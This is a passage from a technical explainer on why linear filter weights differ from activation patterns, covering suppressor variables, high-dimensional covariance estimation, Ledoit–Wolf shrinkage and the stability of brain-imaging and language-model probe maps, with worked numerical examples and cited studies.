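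Penalties can still help when data are scarce. The quality of a pattern depends on how closely the output follows the factor, so a penalty that improves the predictions can also improve the pattern, however it changes the weights. A researcher who has reason to believe that only a few regions are active can put the sparsity penalty on the pattern itself. This is easy to do when regressing the inputs on the prediction, because the entries of a are the regression coefficients.

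### A simulation with 64 channels

To compare the maps with a known truth, Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid. The signal had two blobs with opposite signs, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A disturbance overlapped the signal in the upper left and had a second blob in the upper right, where there was no signal. The signal's value was the class label, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% disturbance and 30% further noise, which was correlated across channels.

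The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, each with a new random noise covariance. They fitted logistic regression to each dataset three times: with no penalty, with a penalty on the squared weights, and with the lasso's sparsity penalty. They then correlated each resulting map with the signal's true pattern across the 64 channels.

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
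| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, sparsity penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, squared penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns computed from the weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where the channels can only help to cancel the disturbance. These weights recurred across datasets, so a significance test would have found them reliably different from zero. A channel with a reliably nonzero weight may still be a suppressor.

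The three filters looked very different, but their patterns were nearly the same. The patterns also varied much less across the datasets than the filters did, so Haufe and colleagues consider it more justifiable to average patterns than filters, provided the patterns are on a common scale.

The plain correlations did worse than the covariances because a channel's correlation with the signal also depends on how much variance comes from other sources. Suppose the signal contributes a variance of 1 to each of two channels, while other sources contribute 3 to one and 15 to the other. The correlations with the signal are 1/√4 = 0.5 and 1/√16 = 0.25, although the signal is equally strong in both. In the simulation, the disturbance lowered the correlations in the upper left corner in the same way.

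Covariance can exaggerate the importance of a large artefact, such as a muscle twitch, that happens to correlate slightly with the target. With a target of variance 1, a brain signal with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 has a covariance of 0.8. An artefact with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 has a covariance of 1, so it would look more important on the map. Haufe and colleagues accept that correlations may be the better choice in such cases.

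The simulation is strong evidence against reading the weights as a map of the signal. But there was no evidence that the transformation works better than the simpler covariance of each channel with the known class, because the maps from the two methods did not differ significantly. The simulation also used favourable conditions, with about 16 samples per channel. A brain-imaging study usually has far more voxels than people, which makes the weights much harder to estimate.

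### Electrical sources in the head

A recording without labels is a better test of what the transformation adds, because there is no external target whose covariance with each input could be computed instead. Haufe and colleagues used five minutes of electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical potentials on the scalp, from a person sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed. From the 59 electrodes, they extracted the five components with the most pronounced alpha rhythm, an oscillation at 8 to 13 cycles per second that is strong when people relax.

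The researchers used physics as an independent check. The skull and scalp blur electrical signals, so a small active patch of brain produces a smooth, predictable distribution of potentials across the electrodes. For each component, the researchers searched for the single source whose predicted distribution best matched the pattern. They repeated the search with the filter in place of the pattern, which they describe as conceptually wrong and did only as a demonstration.

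The best single source matched the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. Fitting the patterns gave two sources in the central part of the brain, one on each side, and three towards the back. These locations agree with earlier research on resting rhythms in the motor and visual systems. The filters had their largest weights over the centre of the head, even for the three components that came from the back. The best-fitting sources for the filters all lay at the surface of the brain, and would have been in the skull or skin if the search had included those tissues.

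This recording came from one person, and nobody knows where the true sources were. A close fit to a single source shows that a pattern is physically plausible, but not that the source is in the right place. Still, the two sets of correlations differ widely, and the calculation did not force the patterns to look like the field of a single source.

Haufe and colleagues also analysed recordings from an anaesthetised macaque, in which an electrode in the visual cortex and a magnetic resonance scanner measured activity at the same time. They estimated one filter for the electrical activity and one for the scanner's signal, choosing them so that their outputs correlated as strongly as possible. Both filters had high weights in the places that earlier research would suggest, but they were noisy, and the patterns showed the response more clearly. The electrical pattern peaked at a delay of about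 5 seconds and dipped at about 15, in line with other studies of how blood flow follows neural activity.

### When the prediction still contains noise

In all these examples the predictor extracted its factor well. Suppose instead that a researcher predicts the class in the two-input example from x₁ alone. The filter is (1, 0), and multiplying it by Σ gives

Σw = (3.27, −0.30)

The second entry is no longer zero. The correlation between x₂ and the output is −0.43, strong enough to detect in a fairly small sample. A map of this pattern would wrongly mark x₂ as a place where the target appears with a negative sign.

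The theorem's assumption holds here, as it always does. The error lies in treating the output as if it were the target. Since the inputs are x = a·y + noise, the output w·x consists of (w·a)·y and some leftover noise, and its covariance with the inputs is

Σw = v(w·a)·a + Cw

where v is the variance of the target. The first term has the direction of the true pattern. The second is the covariance between the noise in each input and the noise left in the output. For x₁ alone, the two terms are (2.25, 0) and (1.02, −0.30). For the best filter they are (2.25, 0) and (0.42, 0), so the second term no longer points towards x₂. In general, Cw has the direction of a only if w is proportional to C⁻¹a, which makes w the best filter. (The one exception is a filter that leaves no noise in its output, for which Cw is zero.) A suppressor therefore drops out of the pattern when the predictor has made full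 use of it, and may reappear when the predictor has used it too little or not at all.

Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in the output will make noise channels appear in the pattern. They recommend checking the predictor's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. That is sensible, but high accuracy is not enough to trust the pattern. The classifier that uses x₁ alone is right about 93% of the time. Many researchers would consider that excellent, and with real data they would not know that 99% was possible.

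Penalised regression has the same difficulty, because the penalty pulls the weights away from their best values. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity it minimises, which is equivalent to adding λ to every diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it. In the two-class example, the filter is then proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30).

| Penalty λ | Filter, up to scale | Σw |
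|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2.67, 0) |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | (2.97, −0.15) |
| very large | (1, 0) | (3.27, −0.30) |

As the penalty grows, the filter approaches the difference between the class means, and its pattern approaches that difference multiplied by Σ. Haufe and colleagues describe this pattern as the class difference "smoothed" by the covariance of the data. Researchers can rarely omit the penalty when they analyze brain scans, so some smoothing is normal.

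*Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* illustrates the transformation with two hypothetical brain connections and a cognitive score y. The first connection measures y minus the effect of head motion, and the second measures only head motion. Adding the two predicts y perfectly. But if a penalty holds the second weight at a half while the first stays at 1, the prediction becomes y minus half the motion, and its covariance with the second connection is minus half the variance of the motion. A negative value is usually read to mean that a stronger connection goes with a lower predicted score, so a researcher would report a measure of head motion as a negative indicator of cognitive ability.

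This mistake is easy to avoid if the true scores are known. The covariance of x₂ with the actual class is zero, however badly any predictor performs. To find where the target appears in the data, it is therefore safer to use covariances with the actual target than with a penalised prediction of it.

Repeating the analysis in new samples might not expose the mistake. In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) found that transformed weights were much more reliable than the original regression weights, and more reliable for traits that the models predicted more accurately. They also proved that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a map to have low error. The classifier based on x₁ alone shows why it isn't sufficient, since its pattern would give x₂ an entry near −0.30 in every large sample.

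### Predictors that ignore part of the brain

Mauri and colleagues raise a different objection. They trained a linear method to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, but fixed the weights at zero across large parts of the image. One predictor could use only a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that widen with age, and another could use only one hemisphere. Both still predicted age well, with average errors within 6% of that of a predictor using the whole image.

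The researchers transformed the two sets of weights and got very similar maps that covered the whole brain. Neither map showed that its predictor ignored most of the image or an entire hemisphere. Mauri and colleagues therefore call the technique highly misleading as an account of how a predictor works.

The result follows from the definition of the pattern, which is the covariance of each input with the prediction, divided by the variance of the prediction. The weights therefore affect the pattern only through the predictions they produce. Before the division, two predictors' entries for voxel j differ by the covariance of that voxel with the difference between their predictions. If the predictions largely agree, so do the patterns, wherever the weights are. Because ageing affects the whole brain, a prediction made from one hemisphere also covaries with voxels in the other.

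A defender of the transformation can accept all of this. A pattern describes how the predicted quantity shows up in the data, and ageing does show up in the hemisphere that the predictor did not use. The two maps also closely resembled the generative map that Mauri and colleagues estimated from the participants' real ages. By that standard, the transformation recovered the effect of age from predictors that used only part of the brain. The experiment therefore counts as a success if the transformation is meant to show where age appears in the scans, but not if it is meant to show what the model uses.

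Haufe and colleagues invited the first reading to some extent by writing about making backward models "interpretable" in their original paper. Their later paper, *Explainable AI needs formalization*, is more precise. It distinguishes the developer who wants to remove unused inputs from the physician who wants to know whether a model relies on inputs without biological relevance. It argues that no single explanation can serve both, and it describes the pattern as relating a fitted model to each input separately. The experiment by Mauri and colleagues shows that the developer can't use the pattern to find out which inputs are unused, but can read this directly from the weights. If a scanner fault corrupted the left side of every image, a predictor that used only the right side would make the same predictions as before, and we could learn this only from its weights.

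Auditing a model for bias can require both its weights and its pattern. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute, such as the applicant's sex. An auditor can't tell from the weight alone whether the model exploits the attribute or uses it to remove a difference between men and women from other inputs. Apart from scale, the pattern entry for sex is the covariance between sex and the model's score, so it is zero exactly when men and women receive the same average score. A model that gives sex no weight can still have a nonzero entry, because other inputs, such as gaps in employment, may differ between the sexes. The auditor would need the weight to tell whether changing only the recorded sex would change an applicant's score, and the pattern to tell whether the scores favour one group on average.

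## Why the covariance of many inputs is hard to estimate

The covariance table links the filter to the pattern, and in the worked examples we knew its entries. In practice a researcher has to estimate them from a limited sample, and their number grows with the square of the number of inputs.

### More unknowns than samples

For p inputs, the table has p variances on its diagonal and p(p − 1)/2 different covariances off it, since the covariance of any two inputs appears twice. Together that makes

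p(p + 1)/2

unknowns. Two inputs have 3. A language model represents each fragment of text as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. For 4,096 activations, the count is 4,096 × 4,097/2, or about 8.4 million. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, predicted intelligence from 70,500 connections, each a measure of how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. A covariance table for those inputs has about 2.5 billion unknowns. Mauri and colleagues point out that with voxels as inputs, the unknowns outnumber the training samples by orders of magnitude. The pattern, by contrast, has only p entries.

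When p is at least as large as n, the sample covariance Σ̂ has no inverse. We compute Σ̂ by subtracting the sample mean from every sample and averaging the products of the deviations. The n deviations add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. With p ≥ n, this means the samples don't vary in at least one direction. For a nonzero filter w in that direction, w·x has the same value in every sample, so Σ̂w = 0. An inverse would have to turn zero back into w, which no matrix can do.

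Suppose we measure two voxels in two people and get (1, 2) and (3, 8). The deviations from the mean are (−1, −3) and (1, 3), so the variances are 1 and 9, the covariance is 3, and the determinant of the covariance matrix is 1 × 9 − 3² = 0. The filter (3, −1), which computes 3x₁ − x₂, gives 1 for both people. It appears to have no noise in this sample, so a method that maximises the ratio of signal to noise would give it unlimited weight, even though a third person would almost certainly have a different value.

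With 200 people and 70,500 connections, there are at least 70,301 independent directions of this kind. Scanning each person for longer would make the measurement of every connection more precise but would not remove any of these directions.

### Distortion before the inverse fails

With more samples than inputs, the estimated covariance matrix usually has an inverse, but that inverse can still be badly wrong. Each eigenvector of the matrix has an eigenvalue ℓ, which is the variance of the data along that direction. (We write ℓ because λ is the penalty in ridge regression.) Inverting the matrix keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each ℓ with 1/ℓ, so an eigenvalue that is much too small becomes one that is much too large.

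The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how far the eigenvalues stray. Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The true covariance is then the identity, and every true eigenvalue is 1. As the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 what happens to the sample eigenvalues when p and n both grow while their ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. For γ up to 1, their distribution approaches the density

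f(ℓ) = √((ℓ₊ − ℓ)(ℓ − ℓ₋)) / (2πγℓ)

between the limits ℓ₋ = (1 − √γ)² and ℓ₊ = (1 + √γ)². With two samples per input, γ is 0.5 and the eigenvalues spread from about 0.09 to 2.9. The largest is 34 times the smallest, although the inputs vary equally in every direction. *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* warns that someone looking at such a spread might conclude that some directions in the data are more informative than others. When γ exceeds 1, a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, as *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) sets out.

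The average of 1/ℓ under this law is 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.5 the inverse is on average twice as large as it should be. The inflation comes from overfitting. Each diagonal entry of an inverse covariance is 1 divided by the variance that remains in one input after we predict it from all the others. Independent inputs can't predict each other, so the true remaining variance is 1. But a least-squares fit on the p − 1 other inputs still reproduces about p/n of the variance in its own sample by chance. The remaining variance then appears to be 1 − γ, and its inverse 1/(1 − γ).

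The inflation does harm because it is uneven. A uniform inflation would leave the filter's direction unchanged, and only the direction matters. At γ = 0.5 the values of 1/ℓ range from 0.34 to almost 12, when all of them should be 1. Suppose an analyst knows the pattern a exactly and has to estimate only the covariance. The best filter points along a, but the estimated filter, Σ̂⁻¹a, is off by an angle whose cosine is √(1 − γ), which is 45 degrees at γ = 0.5. With 4,096 activations, γ = 0.5 corresponds to 8,192 samples. Reducing the average inflation to 10% would take about 45,000.

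### When ignoring correlations predicts better

A predictor can avoid inverting the covariance matrix by treating the inputs as independent, as naive Bayes does. If each input has the same variance in both classes, naive Bayes weights it by the difference between its class means divided by its variance, so it needs p variances and no covariances.

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares this independence rule with linear discriminant analysis that plugs in the sample covariance, using the pseudoinverse where no inverse exists. The comparison uses the worst-case error rate over all pairs of Gaussian classes that are at least a given distance apart and whose covariance has eigenvalues within fixed bounds. As p/n grows without limit, the worst-case error rate of discriminant analysis tends to one half, the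 same as guessing.

Their proof uses independent inputs, for which the correct filter is the class difference. The pseudoinverse confines the filter to the directions that the samples span, which are unrelated to the class difference. With 200 samples and 70,500 inputs, these directions contain on average less than 0.3% of the class difference's squared length. If the best possible error rate were 2.3%, discriminant analysis would typically misclassify about 46% of cases, even with the true class means.

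The independence rule can do much better. Bickel and Levina's guarantee for it requires only that the logarithm of p be small compared with n, so p may be far larger than n. The price depends on K, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation table. If the best classifier's error rate is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z, the independence rule's error rate is, in the limit, at most the probability that it exceeds

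z · 2√K / (1 + K)

In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, K is about 7.6 and the best possible error rate is 1.0%, so the bound on the independence rule's error is 6.9%. The rule's actual error equals this bound. It uses x₁ alone, because x₂ does not differ between the classes and gets no weight. For a set of leukaemia data, Bickel and Levina put K at roughly 30. With that K, if the best possible error rate were 1%, the independence rule's error would be at most about 21%. They note that the independence rule performed much better than discriminant analysis on those data.

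Ignoring correlations still increases error when the covariance is known. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives an example in which the independence rule misclassifies 30.9% of cases and the best linear rule misclassifies 6.7%. The guarantee also fails if K is unbounded. If every pair of inputs has the same correlation ρ, for instance because one heartbeat reaches all the channels, the eigenvalues are 1 − ρ and 1 + (p − 1)ρ. With 1,000 inputs and ρ = 0.2, K is 251. As p grows, K keeps growing, and the independence rule's worst-case error approaches chance too.

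Bickel and Levina also assume that the class means shrink toward zero along a known ordering of the inputs, which makes it possible to estimate them well as a whole. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* shows that without such an assumption, errors in thousands of estimated means can accumulate until the independence rule, too, is no better than guessing. With 200 samples, 70,500 independent inputs and a best possible error rate of 2.3%, weighting each input by its estimated class difference gives an error rate of about 42%. If the analyst knew which 200 inputs contained the whole difference and used only those, the error rate would be under 4%.

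The independence rule also matters for explanation, because it gives zero weight to any input whose pattern is zero. When samples are scarce, the better of the two predictors may therefore be the one whose weights are easier to interpret. The independence rule can predict well in that case because it doesn't use suppressors, which would require accurate covariances. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) treats the two rules as the ends of a scale set by a penalty, where a penalty of zero gives discriminant analysis and an unlimited penalty gives a rule that ignores correlations.

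### Dividing by a variance or multiplying by it

A filter needs the inverse of the covariance, whereas a pattern needs the covariance itself. Suppose the target is y = w·x plus noise of variance σ², and we estimate w by least squares from n samples. Along an eigenvector with variance ℓ, the error in the estimated filter has a standard deviation of about

σ / √(nℓ)

The smaller the variance, the larger the error. To get the pattern, we multiply the filter by the covariance, which multiplies the error by ℓ and leaves

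σ · √(ℓ/n)

The pattern's error is smallest in the directions where the filter's error is largest. If two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95, their sum and difference, both scaled to unit length, have variances of 1.95 and 0.05. The filter's error is then about six times as large along the difference as along the sum, while the pattern's error is about one-sixth as large.

A filter can predict well even when its weights are wrong. In their study of brain-imaging predictors, Chen and colleagues derive the expected prediction error as the noise variance plus the average of ΔwᵀΣΔw, where Δw is the error in the weights. A squared weight error along an eigenvector of Σ therefore adds to the prediction error only in proportion to the corresponding eigenvalue, ℓ. If two inputs are nearly identical, an analyst could set one weight far too high and the other too low by the same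 amount, and the predictions would hardly change.

The pattern also takes little compute. Entry j of Σ̂w is the average over the samples of x_j times ŷ, both measured from their means. For 4,096 activations we need only 4,096 such averages, without building the table with 8.4 million unknowns.

Independent inputs with a variance of 1 again make the comparison simple, because the filter and the pattern then point in the same direction. The table below compares computing the filter from a known pattern with computing the pattern from a known filter.

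| p/n | Sample eigenvalues (true value 1) | Average of 1/ℓ | Error in the filter Σ̂⁻¹a | Error in the pattern Σ̂w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.1 | 18° | 18° |
| 0.5 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 2 | 45° | 35° |
| 0.9 | 0.003 to 3.80 | 10 | 72° | 43° |
| 2 | half are 0, the rest 0.17 to 5.83 | no inverse | no inverse | 55° |

With ten samples per input, the filter and the pattern are about equally good. As the number of inputs p approaches the number of samples n, the filter becomes useless, while the pattern gets worse gradually and is still defined when p exceeds n.

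### What p averages cannot settle

Each entry of a pattern has a sampling error of order 1/√n, so the sample correlation between the prediction and an unrelated input is typically off by 0.07 with 200 people and by 0.02 with 2,600. The true entries may be smaller than these errors. If a pattern of length 1 is spread evenly over 70,500 independent inputs, each entry is only about 0.004. With 200 people, the estimated pattern would then be 87 degrees away from the true one, almost at a right angle. Real brain connections vary together, so there are far fewer directions in which the estimate can be wrong, and their estimated patterns are more accurate than this.

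Many entries also mean many comparisons. If 70,500 independent connections had no relation to the prediction, a test at the 5% level would still find about 3,500 of them significant, and the largest correlation in a sample of 200 would be around 0.3. Correcting for the number of tests removes most of these false findings, but also many true ones. Tian and Zalesky tested every connection for an association with three measures of cognition, in 200 overlapping samples of 200 people. After correction, only 24 to 36 of the 200 samples had any significant connection, depending on the measure and the method, whereas all 200 had at least one when the test was for differences between the sexes.

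A third limit is that the pattern computed on the training data is the same for every predictor that fits those data perfectly, including ones that fail completely on new people. A perfect fit is easy when p is at least n. It makes the prediction ŷ equal the target y for every training sample, so the pattern is just the covariance of each input with the target, as it is for least squares. Computing the pattern on people the predictor has not seen avoids this problem, but if the predictions are poor, the pattern will mostly reflect the noise in them.

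Ridge regression shows what happens short of a perfect fit. If c contains the covariances of the inputs with the target in the training sample, the pattern from the training data is proportional to

Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹c

Along each eigenvector, this multiplies c by ℓ/(ℓ + λ). With a penalty of λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its covariance with the target, and one with variance 1/9 keeps 10%. The pattern is a smoothed version of c and approaches c as the penalty shrinks to zero. Smoothing reduces sampling error, but it can give suppressors a false entry, as in the two-class example.

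### How much filters and patterns change between samples

We can measure the instability by splitting a group of people in two, fitting a predictor to each half separately, and correlating the resulting maps. Tian and Zalesky did this 100 times with halves of 200 unrelated young adults. Chen and colleagues did it with 5,260 children, using halves of about 2,630 and about 87,600 connections. Both studies tried several methods, but the results below are for kernel ridge regression. The three rows from Chen and colleagues show averages over several measures.

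| Target | People per half | Accuracy (correlation of predicted and true scores) | Agreement of filters | Agreement of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystallised intelligence (Tian and Zalesky) | 200 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Sex (Tian and Zalesky) | 200 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Cognition (Chen and colleagues) | 2,630 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Personality (Chen and colleagues) | 2,630 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
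| Mental health (Chen and colleagues) | 2,630 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The two studies differ in participants' ages, scan length and measures, so rows from different studies are not directly comparable. In the larger study, even patterns from 200 children agreed better than filters from 2,630. In the smaller one, the patterns' advantage was modest and erratic. For crystallised intelligence, the patterns' agreement had a standard deviation of 0.21 across the 100 splits, compared with 0.06 for the filters.

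The patterns in the larger study were also more stable than the plain statistics for each connection, which reached 0.58 for cognition and 0.25 for mental health. Much of this extra stability probably comes from smoothing by the penalty, which is a reason for caution. The mental health predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true scores and explained about half a percent of the variance. An agreement of 0.53 between two maps based on such predictions is weak evidence that the maps show where mental health appears in the brain.

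Earlier studies reported much more stable filters because they compared filters trained on overlapping cross-validation sets. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people. When Tian and Zalesky compared ridge regression filters this way, the agreement was above 0.98, but it was only 0.11 to 0.15 between filters trained on separate halves of the data. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also uses overlapping data to measure the stability of probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations. Across 200 resamplings, the average cosine between the resampled and original probe directions was 0.74 to 0.80 in the early layers and above 0.80 in later ones. Because each resample draws from the same examples that produced the original direction, probes trained on two independent datasets would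 probably agree less.

Tian and Zalesky also found that using coarser brain maps, with 105 connections instead of 44,850, raised the agreement of the filters from below 0.1 to above 0.3 but reduced accuracy by 9% to 45%. They described this as a trade-off between accuracy and reliability. Chen and colleagues, however, found that higher accuracy went with more stable patterns, and the link was even closer for filters, with a correlation of 0.97 across 36 behavioural measures. The findings are compatible because merging brain regions lowers p, which stabilises the weights but discards information, whereas a target more strongly reflected in the brain improves both the predictions and the weights.

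Adding people helps more than lengthening scans. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) started from an accuracy of 0.33 with 200 people and 14-minute scans. Having 3.5 times as many people raised it to 0.45, while scans 4.1 times as long raised it to 0.40. These figures are for accuracy, not maps, but the same explanation applies to both because the variance of the estimated weights is inversely proportional to the number of people.

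Canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares both look for joint patterns in brain connections and behaviour, but only the first inverts the covariances within each set of variables. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* applied both methods to children's data. For cognitive tests, the leading pair of maps was reproducible between halves of the data with both methods, and partial least squares found two further reproducible pairs. For questionnaires about problem behaviour, almost nothing was reproducible with either method, so avoiding the inverse did not make up for a weak signal.

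Skipping the inverse also helps in language models. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, collected pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa and Yoruba. From the activations of four models, they computed the difference between the two class means, which is the pattern of a known target, and the weights of a logistic probe, which are a filter. They did this separately on each half of the data, with about 30 pairs per half. The mean differences agreed better between halves than the probe weights did in all 23 comparisons, and clearly so in 17.

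Accuracy was again a poor guide to stability. In one model, a probe classified Yoruba messages correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the mean differences from separate halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.10. In another model, an early layer gave a cosine of 0.94 for Yoruba. That stable direction reflected message length, since it had a cosine of 0.997 with the direction separating long messages from short ones.

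## Covariance estimators and what they do to the explanation

An analyst with too few samples can still get a usable inverse covariance by making an assumption about its structure, commonly that the inputs have similar variances and weak correlations, that few inputs are directly related, or that a few latent factors produce most of the correlations. Each assumption affects the filter, because the filter is computed from the inverse. The pattern can be computed without it, and an assumption that improves the filter can put false entries into the pattern if it is also used to compute the pattern.

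### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

Shrinkage averages the sample covariance, which we now call S, with a simple matrix:

(1 − λ)S + λμI

Here μ is the average of the variances on the diagonal of S, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The result has the same eigenvectors as S, but each eigenvalue ℓ becomes (1 − λ)ℓ + λμ. No eigenvalue is smaller than λμ, so the inverse exists for any positive λ, even with more inputs than samples. The filter is the same as the one from ridge regression with a penalty of λμ/(1 − λ), except for its overall scale, which doesn't matter.

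Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, show how to choose λ without trying out many values. They minimise the expected squared error over all entries of the table, divided by p. The error of S is pure sampling variation, since S is correct on average. We call its expected size β². If we treat μ as known, μI has no sampling variation, but it differs from the true covariance by a fixed squared distance α². The expected error of the weighted average is then

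λ²α² + (1 − λ)²β²

which is smallest at

λ = β² / (α² + β²)

The best λ is therefore large when the sample is small or the true covariance is close to μI. At the best λ, shrinkage reduces the expected error of S by a fraction λ.

The denominator in the formula equals the expected squared distance between S and μI, so we can measure it directly. To estimate β², we form the table of products x_i·x_j for each sample, measure its squared distance from S, add up these distances and divide by n². Ledoit and Wolf prove that the resulting λ approaches the best λ as p and n grow together, without assuming any particular distribution. They also warn against judging a sample by its size alone, because they consider estimating the covariance of 100 inputs from 200 samples about as bad as estimating a single variance from two samples.

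Shrinkage can improve prediction a lot. Shen and Dong (2025), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization*, simulated two classes with 200 independent inputs and 200 training samples, where the best possible error rate was about 6.7%. Discriminant analysis misclassified 43.5% of new cases with the plain sample covariance and 11.0% with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. But when the task was to sort descriptions of Brazilian companies into nine economic sectors by word counts, shrinkage raised the error rate from 14.0% to 21.4%. The formula for λ is designed to make the covariance table more accurate, which doesn't always make the classifier better.

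### Shrinkage in the two-input example

In the example with two Gaussian classes, the pattern is (1.5, 0) and the noise covariance C has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The average variance μ is 0.585. After shrinkage, the off-diagonal entries are −0.30(1 − λ) and the variance of x₂ is 0.15(1 − λ) + 0.585λ, so the ratio of the weights is

w₂/w₁ = 0.30(1 − λ) / (0.15(1 − λ) + 0.585λ)

| λ | Weight on x₂ relative to x₁ | Noise variance of the predictor | Error rate |
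|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.02 | 6.9% |

Shrinkage moves the filter closer to the pattern, so the predictor cancels less noise. For Gaussian noise with a known mean, the best λ would be 0.1 with about 42 samples and 0.5 with about 5, so a study of ordinary size with two inputs would use very little shrinkage.

The table shows the loss from shrinkage when C is known. The loss is large here because the best filter depends on a direction with very little noise. The eigenvalues of C are 1.11 and 0.057. The direction with the smaller eigenvalue contains only 9% of the pattern's squared length but supplies two thirds of the squared separation between the classes. At λ = 0.1, shrinkage nearly doubles that eigenvalue, to 0.109, which makes the direction look much less useful than it is.

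Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Effect and Spectral Enhancement of High-Dimensional Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis*, prove a general version of this result. An eigenvector's contribution to the separation is proportional to the squared class difference along it divided by its eigenvalue. When the classes differ along a single eigenvector, regularised discriminant analysis performs worse as that eigenvalue gets smaller, even if the best possible error rate stays the same. Unregularised discriminant analysis doesn't have this weakness. Zhang and colleagues therefore vary the penalty, reducing it for unusually small eigenvalues and increasing it for unusually large ones.

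The choice between shrinking C and shrinking Σ also matters. Without shrinkage, both give a filter in the same direction. But Σ includes variance from the target, which raises its average variance to 1.71, so the same λ adds almost three times as much to its diagonal as to C's. At λ = 0.1, shrinking Σ reduces the ratio of the weights to 0.88, compared with 1.4 for C.

The pattern can go wrong in two ways. If we shrink C at λ = 0.1 to get the filter and then multiply the filter by the true Σ, we get (2.85, −0.09). The entry for x₂ is slightly negative because the predictor has left some of the shared noise in its output. The other error comes from shrinking Σ inside the pattern formula, which gives

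((1 − λ)Σ + λμI)w = (1 − λ)Σw + λμw

The last term is a multiple of the filter. Even with the best filter, (1, 2), the pattern at λ = 0.1 becomes

0.9 × (2.67, 0) + 0.171 × (1, 2) ≈ (2.57, 0.34)

The suppressor reappears in the pattern, even though the predictor is optimal and we started from the true covariance. At λ = 0.5, the pattern is (2.19, 1.71), so x₂ looks almost as informative as x₁.

These two errors have opposite signs, and they cancel exactly if a least-squares or discriminant filter and its pattern use the same shrunken Σ. The pattern is then the covariance of each input with the target, as in least squares without shrinkage. The errors may not cancel exactly if the filter comes from logistic regression.

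### When a few directions dominate

In the earlier example, 1,000 inputs share one disturbance, so every pair has a correlation of 0.2. If each input has a variance of 1, one direction has a variance of about 201 and the other 999 have a variance of 0.8. With 500 samples, the Ledoit–Wolf formula gives λ ≈ 0.05, compared with 1 without the disturbance. The single large direction puts the true covariance so far from the target μI that the formula gives the target little weight, although it suits the other 999 directions, which all have the same variance. At least 500 of those directions have no variance in the sample. Shrinkage raises their variance only to 0.05 instead of the true 0.8, so the estimated inverse variance is 16 times too large.

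Bartz and Müller prove in *Generalizing Analytic Shrinkage for Arbitrary Covariance Structures* that the best λ for covariances of this kind tends to zero as the number of inputs and samples grows. They found the same growth of the largest eigenvalue in share prices, handwritten digits, spoken letters and EEG recordings. To fix this, they shrink every direction except the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue. They estimate whether this reduces the error and, if it does, repeat the step for the next eigenvector.

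Bartz and Müller tested it on EEG recordings from 11 people who had to tell noisy speech sounds from clear ones. The classifier used 427 inputs from 61 electrodes and was trained on 1,000 samples. They then added artificial noise to one electrode.

| Covariance used in discriminant analysis | Accuracy without added noise | Accuracy with the strongest added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 92.3% | 92.3% |
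| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 92.4% | 73.8% |
| Shrinkage outside the largest directions | 93.3% | 93.2% |

Without shrinkage, the accuracy would have stayed at 92.3%, so a λ near zero can't explain the drop to 73.8%. A simplified calculation suggests another cause. If one of 427 independent inputs has a variance of a million and the others have a variance of 1, the formula gives a λ of only 0.002. But the noisy input raises μ to about 2,300, so shrinkage adds about 4.7 to every variance, which is negligible for the noisy input but far too much for the others. Shrinkage can therefore be too weak when a dominant direction is spread over many inputs, or too strong when the direction comes from a single input with an enormous variance.

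Leaving the dominant directions unchanged also preserves the weights that cancel them. The filter then predicts better, but it resembles the pattern less than a more heavily shrunken filter would.

### Estimating the inverse directly

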